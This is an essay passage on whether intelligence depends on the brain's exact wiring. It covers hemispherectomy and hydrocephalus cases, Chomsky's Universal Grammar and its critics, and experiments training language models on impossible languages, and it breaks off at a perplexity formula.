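Surgeons sometimes remove one of a child's cerebral hemispheres (hemispherectomy) or disconnect it from the rest of the brain (hemispherotomy) to stop severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. Unlike C1, these children have usually grown up with two hemispheres and have had years of seizures.

Hertz Pannier (2002) describes a child who had profound aphasia and could not read after a left hemispherotomy at the age of nine. The child soon understood speech again, but speaking and reading recovered slowly and incompletely. Scans a year and a half after the operation showed that language activity had shifted to the right hemisphere, mostly to areas that mirrored those used on the left before surgery. Such a shift therefore does not guarantee full recovery.

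Results in larger groups are also mixed. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer et al., 2004) found that surgery usually changed intelligence scores little. Of the 53 children tested before and after surgery, 34 scored within 15 points of their earlier IQ. But many had low scores to begin with, so a stable IQ often meant a lasting disability.

The cause of the epilepsy made a large difference. Children whose cortex had formed abnormally before birth had the lowest scores for intelligence and language. One likely reason is that the process that disrupted one hemisphere had also affected the other. A child can do fairly well with one hemisphere only if it is healthy.

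### Hydrocephalus

The most famous claims about missing brain tissue concern hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up in the brain's internal cavities, the ventricles, and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. In 1980, the journalist Roger Lewin described the work of the British paediatrician John Lorber in a *Science* article, *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?* Lorber said that a university student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics had "virtually no brain". A scan seemed to show about a millimetre of tissue between the student's ventricles and the surface of the brain, instead of the usual 4.5 centimetres or so.

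Lorber also said that in some of his patients, fluid filled 95% of the skull. Many of these patients were severely disabled, but about half had IQs above 100.

These claims depend on how accurately anyone could measure the remaining tissue, and a thin layer is easy to underestimate. If the inside of the skull were a sphere with a radius of 7 cm, it would hold about 1.4 litres. A lining of tissue 1 cm thick would look like a thin rim on a scan but fill 37% of the space, while a lining 1 mm thick would fill only 4%, or about 60 millilitres. The normal cortex alone is 2 to 4 mm thick, so a small error in reading the scan would change the estimate several times over. Lorber told Lewin that he could not say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150.

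Tissue that appears to be missing may only be compressed. When fluid builds up slowly, it can stretch and flatten the brain while leaving many of its neurons alive. A scan shows where the tissue is and roughly how thick it is, but not how many neurons or connections it contains.

Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier (2007) described a later case in *Brain of a White-Collar Worker*. A 44-year-old man went to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg, and scans showed enormous ventricles surrounded by a thin layer of brain. Doctors had treated him for hydrocephalus as a baby. He was married with two children and worked as a civil servant.

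His IQ was 75 (84 verbal, 70 non-verbal), lower than that of about 95% of people, although popular accounts often describe him as otherwise normal. The published report also gives no measurement to support their claim that 90% of his brain was missing. His life shows that someone can hold a job and raise a family with a severely distorted brain, but it doesn't show that someone with almost no brain can have ordinary intelligence.

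EG and C1 are much better evidence, because researchers tested their abilities in detail and mapped what their remaining tissue does. Similar maps for people with severe hydrocephalus would be useful. Wang and colleagues know of no study of what the cerebellum contributes to these patients' language and thought.

### Whether the tissue gains a new function

Many neuroscientists describe such recoveries as reorganisation, meaning that healthy tissue takes over a function it did not have before. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) argues that this never happens and that recovery strengthens abilities the tissue already had.

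They set three conditions for reorganisation. An area must receive a new input or produce a new output, it must carry out a computation it does not perform in a typical brain, and both changes must affect behaviour. They think even the rewired ferrets do not meet all three.

One of their examples comes from mice, which have a small patch of cortex for each whisker. Researchers destroyed the patch for one whisker. The number of surrounding cells that responded to that whisker did not increase, although it should have if the tissue had reorganised. Some nearby cells that had always responded to it became more responsive, but only after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, so that the mouse had to rely on the remaining one.

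The human evidence mostly fits this account. The right hemisphere is quite active during language in typical children. In one group studied by Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues, aged roughly seven to nine, the active area was on average only 32% larger on the left than on the right. Hertz Pannier likewise interpreted the child's recovery after surgery as a change within a network that already covered both hemispheres. If any healthy tissue could learn any task, EG's left frontal lobe should have been able to learn language, but it did not.

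Some findings are harder to explain in this way. Newport and colleagues point out that reading braille activates the visual cortex of people born blind, and that reaching with the feet activates the hand area in people born without arms. Makin and Krakauer reply that most of the cortex can handle more than one sense, so existing responses to touch may only have become stronger. Another possible exception is the language region in the right half of EG's cerebellum, which was more selective for language than the same region in about 80% of other people, where it usually helps with other tasks too. But this is within the normal range, so one person's scan cannot show that the region gained a new function.

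Later work on adults has supported them. *Stable Cortical Body Maps Before and After Arm Amputation* (Schone, Makin and colleagues, 2025) followed three people from before they lost an arm until up to five years afterwards. The map of the missing hand in their brains hardly changed. However, a study of three adults cannot settle what is possible before birth. It is also much harder to prove that cortex never gains a new function at any age than to prove that most famous examples have another explanation.

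If Makin and Krakauer are right, the brain can tolerate the loss of a hemisphere because the other one can do the job, much as the body can manage with one kidney. This would still count against the view that intelligence requires exact wiring, because the hemispheres are not exact copies. It would also mean that healthy brains share a good deal of innate organisation.

### Where the brain is fragile

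Damage that an infant can overcome often leaves an adult with permanent aphasia. An adult's right hemisphere has the corresponding areas, but it usually cannot take over language fully. The timing of the damage also matters, which challenges the idea that the right organisation is enough.

Earlier brain damage does not always lead to a better outcome, though. *Structural networking of the developing brain*, a review of research on development and neurosurgery, describes a study of children who had had strokes at different ages. Earlier strokes were associated with weaker thinking skills overall, though the relationship was not linear. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that early damage to the cerebellum causes more severe and longer-lasting language problems than later damage, the reverse of the usual pattern for language.

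A fault in one gene can do more harm than losing a hemisphere. In *ASPM Is a Major Determinant of Cerebral Cortical Size*, Bond and colleagues (2002) studied families with primary microcephaly. Children with this condition inherit two faulty copies of a gene that affects how many neurons the brain produces. People with the condition have a small cortex that otherwise looks largely normal, and they usually have mild to moderate intellectual disability. MCPH1, the gene whose human version may have improved working memory in monkeys, causes a similar condition when both copies are faulty.

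About half the members of a British family, the KE family, have a severe speech disorder that runs through three generations. Affected members have trouble with the rapid, precise mouth movements that speech requires, and many also have trouble with grammar. Lai, Fisher and colleagues (2001), in *A Forkhead-Domain Gene Is Mutated in a Severe Speech and Language Disorder*, traced the disorder to a change of one DNA letter in one copy of the gene FOXP2.

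Their other abilities suffer less. *Praxic and Nonverbal Cognitive Deficits in a Large Family* (Vargha-Khadem et al., 1995) reports an average non-verbal IQ of 86 in affected members and 104 in their unaffected relatives, though the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. So the gene is neither specific to language nor necessary for intelligence in general.

One wrong letter of DNA can impair speech for life, yet C1 speaks well without a left hemisphere. A stroke destroys tissue but leaves the genome intact in the surviving cells, so C1's right hemisphere could still develop by the usual rules. A faulty gene is present in both hemispheres from the start, so there is no unaffected half to take over. These genetic disorders fit the argument from a small genome quite well, because they suggest that a brain can lose a lot of wiring but depends heavily on the rules that produce it.

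### How cases come to be published

People with unusual brains are more likely to become famous case studies if they do well. EG volunteered because she found her own brain interesting. Asaridou and colleagues chose C1 for close study from a group of 40 children with brain injuries, partly because of how her language had developed. She came from a well-educated family and had never had seizures. Newport and colleagues looked for participants with few other medical problems, which makes the effect of the stroke clearer but leaves out many of the worst-affected children.

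Doctors had described only nine earlier cases of C1's condition. They assessed general thinking skills in seven, three of whom had no delay, and language in six, two of whom had no delay. However, two of the four children with delayed language were only 27 and 30 months old when doctors tested them. C1 was also well behind at 30 months, so doctors would have recorded a poor outcome if they had tested her only then. When doctors tested one of those two children again at age 12, the child's language had improved but was still borderline.

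There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Most people never have a brain scan unless something is wrong, so those who live normally with a missing piece of brain may never find out, and nobody knows how many of them there are. EG learned about hers by accident, and she expects doctors to discover more such brains as scans become more common.

These biases make it impossible to estimate from the published cases how often a child with such damage will do well. They matter less for whether such a child can do well at all, because one well-documented success would show that.

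### What follows for wiring and material

EG's case alone refutes the claim that ordinary intelligence requires the usual wiring of a human brain. C1's case is more extreme, though her scores are more uneven. She has no connections within the left hemisphere and none of those that normally join the two hemispheres.

A defender of exact wiring could reply that the right hemisphere has its own complete set of essential circuits. But in C1 and in the people who had early strokes, that hemisphere supports language along with much else, and Martin and colleagues found that the arrangement differs from the usual one. The defender would then have to claim that only the general arrangement matters. These cases mostly support that claim about innate organisation, since language nearly always ended up in one of two mirror-image places, and a faulty gene in every cell could disrupt it. Whether any of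 this organisation is specific to language is a separate question, which bears on Chomsky's Universal Grammar.

Thought can survive the loss of half the cortex, but in every one of these cases living human neurons still do all the thinking. The cases therefore give no support to the idea that thought might survive without any neurons.

These cases also don't show that an artificial mind would be easy to build. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, makes a related point about differences in intelligence between people, using the example of a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may be no faster than an inventor's first crude vehicle, but it contains almost all the design work needed for a fast car and could be repaired in an afternoon. Similarly, a brain without a left hemisphere still contains nearly everything that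 evolution built into human brains. An engineer starting with silicon would have to build from scratch whatever the surviving half contributes.

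## What Chomsky claims is innate

After a large left-hemisphere stroke around birth, language usually develops in the matching areas of the right hemisphere, so something in development must guide it there. Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that people inherit something more specific, a part of the mind specialised for language. If he is right, a general ability to learn would not be enough for a child to acquire English or Japanese. But his claim is about this specialisation, and a mind can be innately specialised without being made of neurons.

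### A faculty that grows

Chomsky (2005), in *Three Factors in Language Design*, describes the language faculty as an "organ of the body", comparable to the visual systems of mammals and the navigation systems of insects. He uses "organ" to mean a subsystem with its own design that performs a particular kind of computation. Experience triggers its development and shapes the result, so a child in Osaka ends up speaking Japanese. But children don't work out how to acquire a language, just as they don't work out how to grow taller, and Chomsky thinks "growth" may be a better word for the process than "learning". He compares it to canalisation, Waddington's term for robust development.

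This growth produces knowledge of a language, which linguists call competence. Chomsky's claims are mainly about competence rather than performance, which is the use of that knowledge in speaking and understanding. When a tired person gets lost in a long sentence, their performance suffers, but the grammar in their mind has not changed.

Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, defines Universal Grammar as the theory of the genetic component of the language faculty, whatever that component turns out to be. He gives the example of his granddaughter, who picked out some of the sounds around her as language and went on to learn it, while her pet kitten, with the same experience, could not even pick out the sounds. He says the difference must be either genetic or a miracle.

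On this definition, Universal Grammar almost has to exist. Chomsky says that if children learn language through a combination of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes, then that combination is Universal Grammar. Most of his critics could accept this. They dispute innate specialisation, the stronger claim that some inborn mechanisms are specific to language. The kitten example does not support that claim, because a kitten cannot learn algebra either, and few people would conclude from this that humans have an inborn algebra faculty.

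### Turning a statement into a question

The main argument for the stronger claim is the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children know more about their language than they could have learned from the speech they hear. Chomsky's best-known example is how English speakers form yes-or-no questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" A child who heard only short examples like this could explain them with either of two rules.

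| Statement | Word-order rule: move the first "is" to the front | Structural rule: move the main clause's "is" to the front |
|---|---|---|
| The man is happy. | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? |
| The man who is tall is happy. | Is the man who tall is happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |

The rules give different results only when the subject contains a clause, such as "who is tall". English speakers follow the structural rule, although the word-order rule looks simpler. A learner could apply the word-order rule by scanning from left to right, without knowing what a clause is.

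In the 1980s, the linguists Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested children aged three to five by having them ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions. An adult might say, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The children made many mistakes, but none of them asked, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", as the word-order rule would require. Their most common mistake was to say "is" three times, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" This mistake is hard to interpret, because the first "is" could be a copy of either of the others.

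van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, give a Dutch example. Speakers can shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "das goed", but they cannot shorten "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is") to "ik weet wat das". In both sentences "dat" and "is" stand next to each other. In the second, though, the verb occupies a position at the end of an embedded clause, so the two words are not neighbours in the sentence's structure. No parent teaches this. Parents who mention the short form at all tend to discourage it everywhere as too informal.

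The argument has three premises: children learn the structural rule, the speech they hear contains too little evidence for it, and their general ways of learning do not favour it. If all three are true, children have an inborn inductive bias towards structural rules that is specific to language. Every learner needs some inductive bias, because any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many rules. The dispute is therefore about where this bias comes from.

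### From many rules to Merge

The idea of Universal Grammar has stayed much the same over the decades, but van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro point out that its proposed contents have changed radically. Chomsky at first thought Universal Grammar supplied a format for grammatical rules and a procedure for choosing the best of the grammars that fit the child's evidence. The format had to exclude nearly all other grammars for the child to have any chance of finding the right one, so it needed many intricate conditions that applied only to language.

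The Principles and Parameters model, which took shape around 1980, replaced this format with fixed principles and a limited number of parameters that experience sets like switches. In English, for example, a verb comes before its object, and in Japanese it comes after. Thirty two-way switches would allow about a billion grammars (2³⁰), but a child would need only 30 bits of information to choose among them. In a version by the linguist Charles Yang, newborns start with every possible grammar, and experience gradually makes some more probable than others. The learning rule could then be quite general, even though the options were innate.

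Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, reduced the specialised part much further. They distinguished a broad language faculty, which includes the systems for producing speech or sign and for forming concepts, from a narrow one, which is only an abstract computation. They proposed that the narrow faculty consists of recursion and its links to the other systems, and that it is the only part unique to humans. Recursion produces unlimited expressions from a limited set of elements. For example, there is no longest sentence, because adding "Mary thinks that" to the front of any sentence makes a longer one.

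Comparisons with other animals gave Hauser and colleagues a reason to think that the uniquely human part of language is small. Researchers once thought that hearing sharp boundaries between similar speech sounds was a human adaptation for speech, but then found that chinchillas and macaques hear them too. Several other mammals have the lowered larynx that people use in speaking. Young songbirds learn their songs by listening to adults and go through a babbling stage. As far as Hauser and colleagues could tell, none of these animals combines signals without limit.

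In his 2005 paper, Chomsky calls the basic operation Merge. In the simplest case, it takes two items and forms a set:

Merge(A, B) = {A, B}

Merging "is" and "happy" gives {is, happy}. Because the result can itself go into another Merge, the operation builds structures of any size. In a simplified form, the example sentence becomes

{ {the, {man, {who, {is, tall}}}}, {is, happy} }

A set has no order, so {is, happy} and {happy, is} are the same. Robert Berwick and Chomsky use this fact to explain the question rule in their 2016 book *Why Only Us*. They argue that words acquire an order only when a speaker turns a structure into sound or sign. On this view, the rules of grammar can refer only to how deeply an item is nested, not to "the first 'is'", because the structures they apply to have no first word. In the example, the main clause's "is" lies inside two pairs of brackets and the other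 "is" inside five, so a search that starts from the outside finds the correct one first.

Merge can also take an item from inside a structure and combine it with the whole, which leaves two copies of the item. In "What did Mary read?", one copy of "what" is at the front and the other is the object of "read", but speakers pronounce only the first. Pronouncing both would help listeners, who have to work out where "what" belongs. Chomsky argues that speakers leave one out because language is better suited to efficient computation than to communication.

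Chomsky's theory also requires items for Merge to combine. The 2005 paper includes in Universal Grammar a structured inventory of possible words, closely related to human concepts. Chomsky admits that linguists can do little more than describe how people use these concepts to talk about the world. A mutation that supplied Merge would therefore explain how people combine concepts, but not where the concepts came from.

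### A small genome and a rich grammar

The genome has enough room for a rich Universal Grammar, but it would have to encode one by directing the growth of circuits that follow the rules, rather than by listing the rules as a book does. Those circuits would have to grow through the same cellular processes that build the rest of the brain. Evolution would also have needed enough time to add each rule, and each rule would have had to be useful enough to persist.

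Chomsky presents the difficulty as one of evolution, not storage. The more intricate the conditions specific to language are, he argues, the less hope there is of explaining how they arose. He dates the appearance of distinctively human mental capacities to perhaps a little over 50,000 years ago, or about 2,000 generations ago. Hauser and colleagues add that the fine details of grammar are only weakly connected to how well people communicate, so natural selection would have done little to favour them one by one.

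In the 2005 paper, Chomsky addresses this problem by relying much less on genes to explain language. He names three influences on its growth: genetic endowment, experience, and principles not specific to language. These principles include general methods of analysing data, constraints on how bodies develop, and efficient computation. The genome does not have to encode what these principles supply, much as it does not have to encode the physics of protein folding. Chomsky cites work on cell division in bacteria and on the layout of networks in the cortex as evidence that such principles matter elsewhere in biology.

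He applies this to grammar through what he calls the no-tampering condition. When Merge combines two items, it leaves both unchanged, so later steps never have to revise them. This greatly reduces computation. It also explains why an item that moves leaves a copy behind, since removing the original would alter a completed structure. The genes would then have to supply little more than Merge, perhaps through a slight mutation that rewired the brain of a single person. Chomsky calls this scenario "at best a reasonable guess".

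The appeal to general principles is hard to test, because almost any feature of language can look efficient to someone who already knows it exists. Chomsky concedes that researchers only partly understand the conditions language has to satisfy, and that they must discover these conditions while studying how language satisfies them. But if the structure of grammar comes partly from principles that apply to any efficient computation, that part does not depend on anything peculiar to neurons. A computer might be subject to the same principles, though an operation that takes a brain a lot of effort could be easy for a chip.

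### Objections from linguists

Linguists remain divided over Universal Grammar. According to O'Grady (2012), syntax, language acquisition and differences between languages are each studied by two parallel research programmes, one committed to Universal Grammar and one opposed to it.

#### What children hear

In a 2002 paper, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged the claim that children lack the necessary evidence, complaining that linguists kept repeating it without checking what people say and write. They found sentences that distinguish the structural rule from the word-order rule without much trouble, many of them in the *Wall Street Journal*. Some came from speech to children, such as "Where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?" A learner who always moved the first verb would wrongly move "was".

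Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied in the same year that a newspaper is poor evidence of what a toddler hears. In transcripts of adults talking to two young children, they found that fewer than one question in a thousand was of the relevant kind. They argued that this was too few for children to learn the rule from, since evidence for another rule children learn at about the same age was far more common.

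Rare examples can still add up. If a child hears 500 questions a day and one in 2,000 is informative, that is about 90 informative questions a year. Whether 90 are enough depends on how the child learns, so counting sentences alone cannot settle the question. But the exchange weakened the claim that children might never encounter the evidence.

#### Learning from use

Supporters of usage-based learning, such as the psychologist Michael Tomasello, reject the idea that children begin with abstract grammar. They argue that children first learn particular phrases, such as "Where's the ...?" and "I wanna ...", and gradually notice what similar phrases have in common. Children do this with general abilities, mainly finding patterns and working out what other people intend. The early speech of many children fits this account, because they often use a new verb in only one or two kinds of sentence.

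Chomsky replies that children know more than their early speech shows. He points out that children who still speak in two-word phrases understand much more complex sentences, and that they become confused when small grammatical words are in the wrong places. Limits on memory and attention could keep them from using a grammar they already have. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because children could then produce the same simple speech with or without abstract knowledge of grammar.

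General pattern-finding may also be able to detect structure. People group objects, actions and musical notes into larger units, and a learner who already groups things this way might try structural rules first when learning a language. In that case, children would have an inborn bias towards structure, but not one specific to language.

#### The diversity of languages

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* reports the objection that he discounts how much languages differ. Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson made this case in *The Myth of Language Universals* (2009), arguing that almost every feature linguists have proposed as universal is missing from some language. The linguist Daniel Everett has claimed that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, does not place one clause inside another, which is the most famous use of recursion.

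Chomsky's supporters reply that Universal Grammar describes what children can learn, not what every language contains. If Pirahã has no nested clauses, that would count against the theory only if Pirahã children were also unable to learn a language that has them. Chomsky also rejects the charge that his school studied mostly English. His own early work was on Hebrew, and the first large generative grammar at MIT was of Hidatsa, a Native American language. He adds that one language with a feature is enough to show that Universal Grammar permits it.

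That last point is correct, but it only helps show which features are possible. To show that a feature is impossible, linguists need to know that no language has it and that the reason lies in the human mind, not in history or the demands of communication. Universal Grammar therefore makes its most distinctive predictions about impossible languages, which are invented languages with rules that, it is thought, no human language could have.

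#### Whether recursion belongs to language

Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) raise another objection, to the proposal that recursion is the one new thing in human language. They argue that recursion also occurs in visual cognition. For example, people can see a group of objects as part of a larger group, which is itself part of a still larger one. If so, recursion cannot be the only development that gave humans language. They prefer a view in which the ability to combine is spread across words and constructions rather than located in a central core of syntax.

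In *Evolution of Language Faculty*, Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky reply that many of their critics' examples are irrelevant to the original argument and that experiments could resolve the remaining disagreements. The 2002 paper had suggested looking for recursion in number, navigation and social relationships, and had allowed that recursion may have evolved for one of these. But the more widely recursion occurs in the mind, the more it looks like a general ability that language uses, rather than the specialisation for language that Chomsky proposes.

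### Which tissue, and which material

Chomsky's claim doesn't require the language faculty to be in a certain place, though calling it an organ may suggest that. Hauser and colleagues define the narrow faculty as an abstract computation and say that even recursion runs in the same type of neural tissue as the rest of the brain. The definition doesn't specify which tissue, so a computation that usually develops in the left hemisphere could develop in the right and remain the same computation. EG's language network in the right hemisphere therefore doesn't refute Chomsky's claim.

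The relocation of language after a brain injury does not confirm the claim either. Canalised growth would explain why language so reliably develops elsewhere in the brain, but so would a general learning circuit that exists in both hemispheres and happens to learn language better in some areas than in others. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the right hemisphere supports language with innate machinery used only for language.

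The claim also leaves open what the faculty has to be made of. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours*, quotes a paper in which Jeffrey Watumull and Chomsky call it a "neurobiological Turing machine". A Turing machine is defined only by its symbols, states and rules. The word "neurobiological" describes where this one occurs, but the same rules could in principle run elsewhere.

Chomsky proved that context-free grammars are equivalent to pushdown automata. A context-free grammar consists of rules that replace one symbol with others, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". A pushdown automaton is an abstract machine that can reach only the most recently stored item in its memory. The proof became part of the theory behind compilers, the software that translates programming languages for computers. Every time a compiler analyses a program, a chip processes nested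 structure of this kind. Human grammar is more complicated, and Chomsky insists that linguists must explain the structures people assign to sentences, not just which strings of words are acceptable. But he gives no reason why only neurons could implement a precise theory of those structures.

This theory does not explain why a person says one thing and not another. As Carchidi describes it, people's remarks suit the situation, though their surroundings do not cause them in any fixed way and their variety is unlimited. Descartes thought that no machine could speak this way. Chomsky set out to describe only the computational system that makes such creative speech possible.

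Chomsky suspects that people may never solve this remaining problem. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he compares humans with rats, which can learn complicated mazes but could never learn one that required turning right at every prime number, because they have no concept of primes. Humans presumably lack some concepts too. This would limit what people can understand, but not necessarily what they can build, since evolution produced creative speakers without understanding anything.

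### Thinking machines and swimming submarines

Chomsky's comments on whether machines can think are less hostile than his reputation suggests. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he compared the question to asking whether submarines swim, and said that people can call it swimming if they want to. Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* quotes a similar remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. For Chomsky, the answer depends on how we choose to use the word "think". English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but usually don't say that submarines swim, and this difference isn't explained by anything discovered about submarines.

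He connects this view with Turing, who called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. A contributor quoted in *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013) supports that connection, but the post objects that Chomsky makes Turing sound uninterested in thinking machines, when Turing cared about them a great deal.

Nintil disagrees with the comparison for a different reason. Swimming usually means moving through water by moving parts of the body, and by that definition submarines do not swim, whatever anyone decides. Similarly, if people agreed on what thinking involves, they could investigate whether a given machine does it. The criticism is fair if thinking is a particular kind of process. It matters less for human-level intelligence as Chalmers defines it, which depends on what the system can do.

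Chomsky distinguishes engineering, which tries to make something useful, from science, which tries to understand, though he sees no sharp boundary between them. In *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For*, he told Polychroniou (2023) that if "capabilities" means performance, programs will definitely surpass humans, as calculators did long ago. But he compared using a chatbot to explain how children learn with telling a biologist who studies insect navigation that airline pilots have solved the problem. Pilots may reach their destinations more reliably than insects, but that doesn't explain how insects navigate.

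In a conversation with Chomsky, Moro recalls him saying that it is impossible to build a machine that talks. Moro agrees, but explains that he is distinguishing between simulating an ability and understanding how it works. Read that way, the remark is compatible with what Chomsky told Polychroniou.

### The 2023 essay on ChatGPT

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), an essay in the *New York Times*, raises several objections to language models. Chomsky later told Polychroniou that he and the linguist Ian Roberts were consultants who agreed with the text, and that Watumull was the actual author.

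A child develops a grammar quickly from very little speech, while ChatGPT searches for patterns in hundreds of terabytes of text. The essay concludes from this that the two work in completely different ways. That may well be true, but a system that learns more slowly can still reach the same ability.

Chomsky and colleagues also argue that machine learning offers only description and prediction, not explanation. Someone holding an apple can predict that it will fall when released, but to explain why, the person must also be able to say that it would not have fallen without gravity. Chomsky and colleagues regard such thoughts about what could and could not happen as the mark of true intelligence.

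Their linguistic example is the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people cannot reason with John. They suggest that a program might get this wrong by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where the second sentence leaves out what John ate. By the same pattern, "John is too stubborn to talk to" would be short for "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", and would mean that John refuses to talk to someone or other. They say a program "may well" make this mistake, but report no test of it.

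The argument closest to Universal Grammar concerns impossible languages. According to the essay, humans can acquire only languages of a certain form, but these programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Chomsky told Polychroniou that this is a flaw in their basic design that more data cannot fix. He compared it to a biological theory that listed both the organisms that exist and those that could not exist, without explaining the difference.

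Chomsky and colleagues also say that true intelligence includes moral thinking. When Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to transform Mars for human use, it summarised arguments on both sides and said it had no view. Chomsky and colleagues took this as evidence of moral indifference. However, they also say that the programmers had restricted what ChatGPT could contribute on controversial subjects, so the reply is poor evidence of what such a program could do without those restrictions.

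The essay says that the day when machines surpass human minds "may come", but not while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. It objects to one way of building AI, not to silicon, although many readers took it as a claim that machines cannot be intelligent. It also mixes two conclusions that need different evidence. If language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, they are poor theories of the human language faculty. It would not follow that they use English badly, since a system that could learn every human language and many others would have a wider range than a child.

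Some linguists criticized the essay too. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, the computer scientist Aaronson quotes the linguist Christopher Manning, who found it sad that someone who was a great innovator in his youth was now trying to block new approaches. Manning's remark does not rebut the argument about impossible languages, which researchers can test by training language models on invented languages.

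### Whether all intelligence is specialised

Chomsky's claim about language is part of a wider debate about how the mind is organised. In the 2005 paper, he adopts what the psychologist C. R. Gallistel calls the modular view of learning, which holds that every animal learns through specialised mechanisms, or "instincts to learn", rather than one general method. Chomsky's favourite examples are insects. He told Polychroniou that the desert ants in his backyard have tiny brains but far exceed humans at navigation.

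In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as many simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent alone. One agent might recognise an edge, another might grasp a block, and others might settle conflicts between agents that need the same hand. Minsky rejected any single principle behind the mind, whereas Chomsky, in his later work, tries to derive as much of grammar as possible from one operation and a few general laws.

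The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that the mind is specialised because natural selection solved the particular problems our ancestors faced, such as choosing food and detecting cheats, and each problem needed its own mechanism. Their main evidence comes from a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people fail to see that they must turn over the A and the 7. If the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the child.

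Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have an inborn mechanism for catching cheats. Critics reply that the two puzzles differ logically, because in one people have to work out whether a rule is true, and in the other they have to find who is breaking it. The result therefore shows that people reason better about some subjects than others, but not that a separate inborn mechanism is responsible.

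Someone can accept Universal Grammar and reject this wider picture. Language could be a special case in a mind that mostly learns by general methods, as Byrnes's example of rocket engineering suggests. Chomsky's account of Merge is compatible with this view. He suggests that the first person to have Merge gained intellectual powers far superior to those of others, and an innate mechanism that can combine any ideas could give rise to a very general kind of thought even if the mechanism itself were specialised.

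Minsky, who spent his career trying to build intelligent machines, thought a mind made of specialised parts could still be a machine. If intelligence consists of several hundred different processes rather than one learning rule, engineers would have more to discover and could easily miss something important. That would make human-level AI harder to build, but a computer could still run each process unless something about living tissue prevented it.

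## Tests of Chomsky's claim on language models

Language models acquire grammar without being given the inborn rules that Chomsky attributes to children. Researchers have used them to ask whether a system without human biology can acquire grammar, and whether it learns grammar as a child does. The answers can differ, since a machine could master English by a method that no child uses.

A language model is an artificial neural network trained to predict text. Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* explains that researchers compare each word the model predicts with the actual next word, and adjust its weights until it can produce fluent sentences.

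### Piantadosi's argument

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the psychologist Piantadosi argues that the success of language models undermines almost every strong claim that language is innate. In early 2023, he asked ChatGPT to explain how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier. It produced a coherent story with nested clauses and correctly used pronouns, and a web search found no match for the text after the story's stock opening. He also cites studies of the models' internal states, which contain tree structures much like the ones linguists draw. The models developed these structures while being trained to predict text, without anyone building them in.

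Piantadosi goes further and treats a trained model as a theory of language. He compares training to the work of a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist could write one equation that covers both possibilities:

F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

If measurements of the force F at various distances r fit best when α is close to 0, the inverse-square theory is right. On this view, training a language model also searches a vast space of theories for the one that best predicts text. But the physicist has to interpret only one number, while a language model has billions of weights. Piantadosi admits that nobody deeply understands the model's representations, so Chomsky can still object that the model predicts text without explaining language.

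Piantadosi's argument that a machine can acquire grammar is very strong. It is weaker as an account of how children acquire it, because the poverty of the stimulus argument is about learning from the speech a child hears, and ChatGPT was trained on far more language than that.

### Altering English

The 2023 essay on ChatGPT claimed that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. The experimental support for this claim was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who altered English text in three ways. In one version, they reversed the order of the words after a random point in each sentence. They trained a separate network on each version, and these networks did nearly as well on a grammar test as one trained on ordinary English.

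Mitchell and Bowers used recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage when it predicts the next one.

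They created about a dozen impossible languages, each by applying a different rule to every sentence in a collection of about 100 million words. The rules moved tokens, the pieces a model divides text into. GPT-2, for example, divides "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", and treats the full stop as a token.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | He cleans his very messy bookshelf. |
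| A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| The same reordering in every group of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |

Other languages reversed all or part of each sentence. The one closest to English, called word hop, removed the ending that distinguishes "cleans" from "clean" and put a special character four words after the verb instead. Linguists know of no human language with a rule that depends on counting words like this.

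Kallini and colleagues trained five networks from scratch on each language and tested them on 10,000 new sentences. They measured difficulty by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

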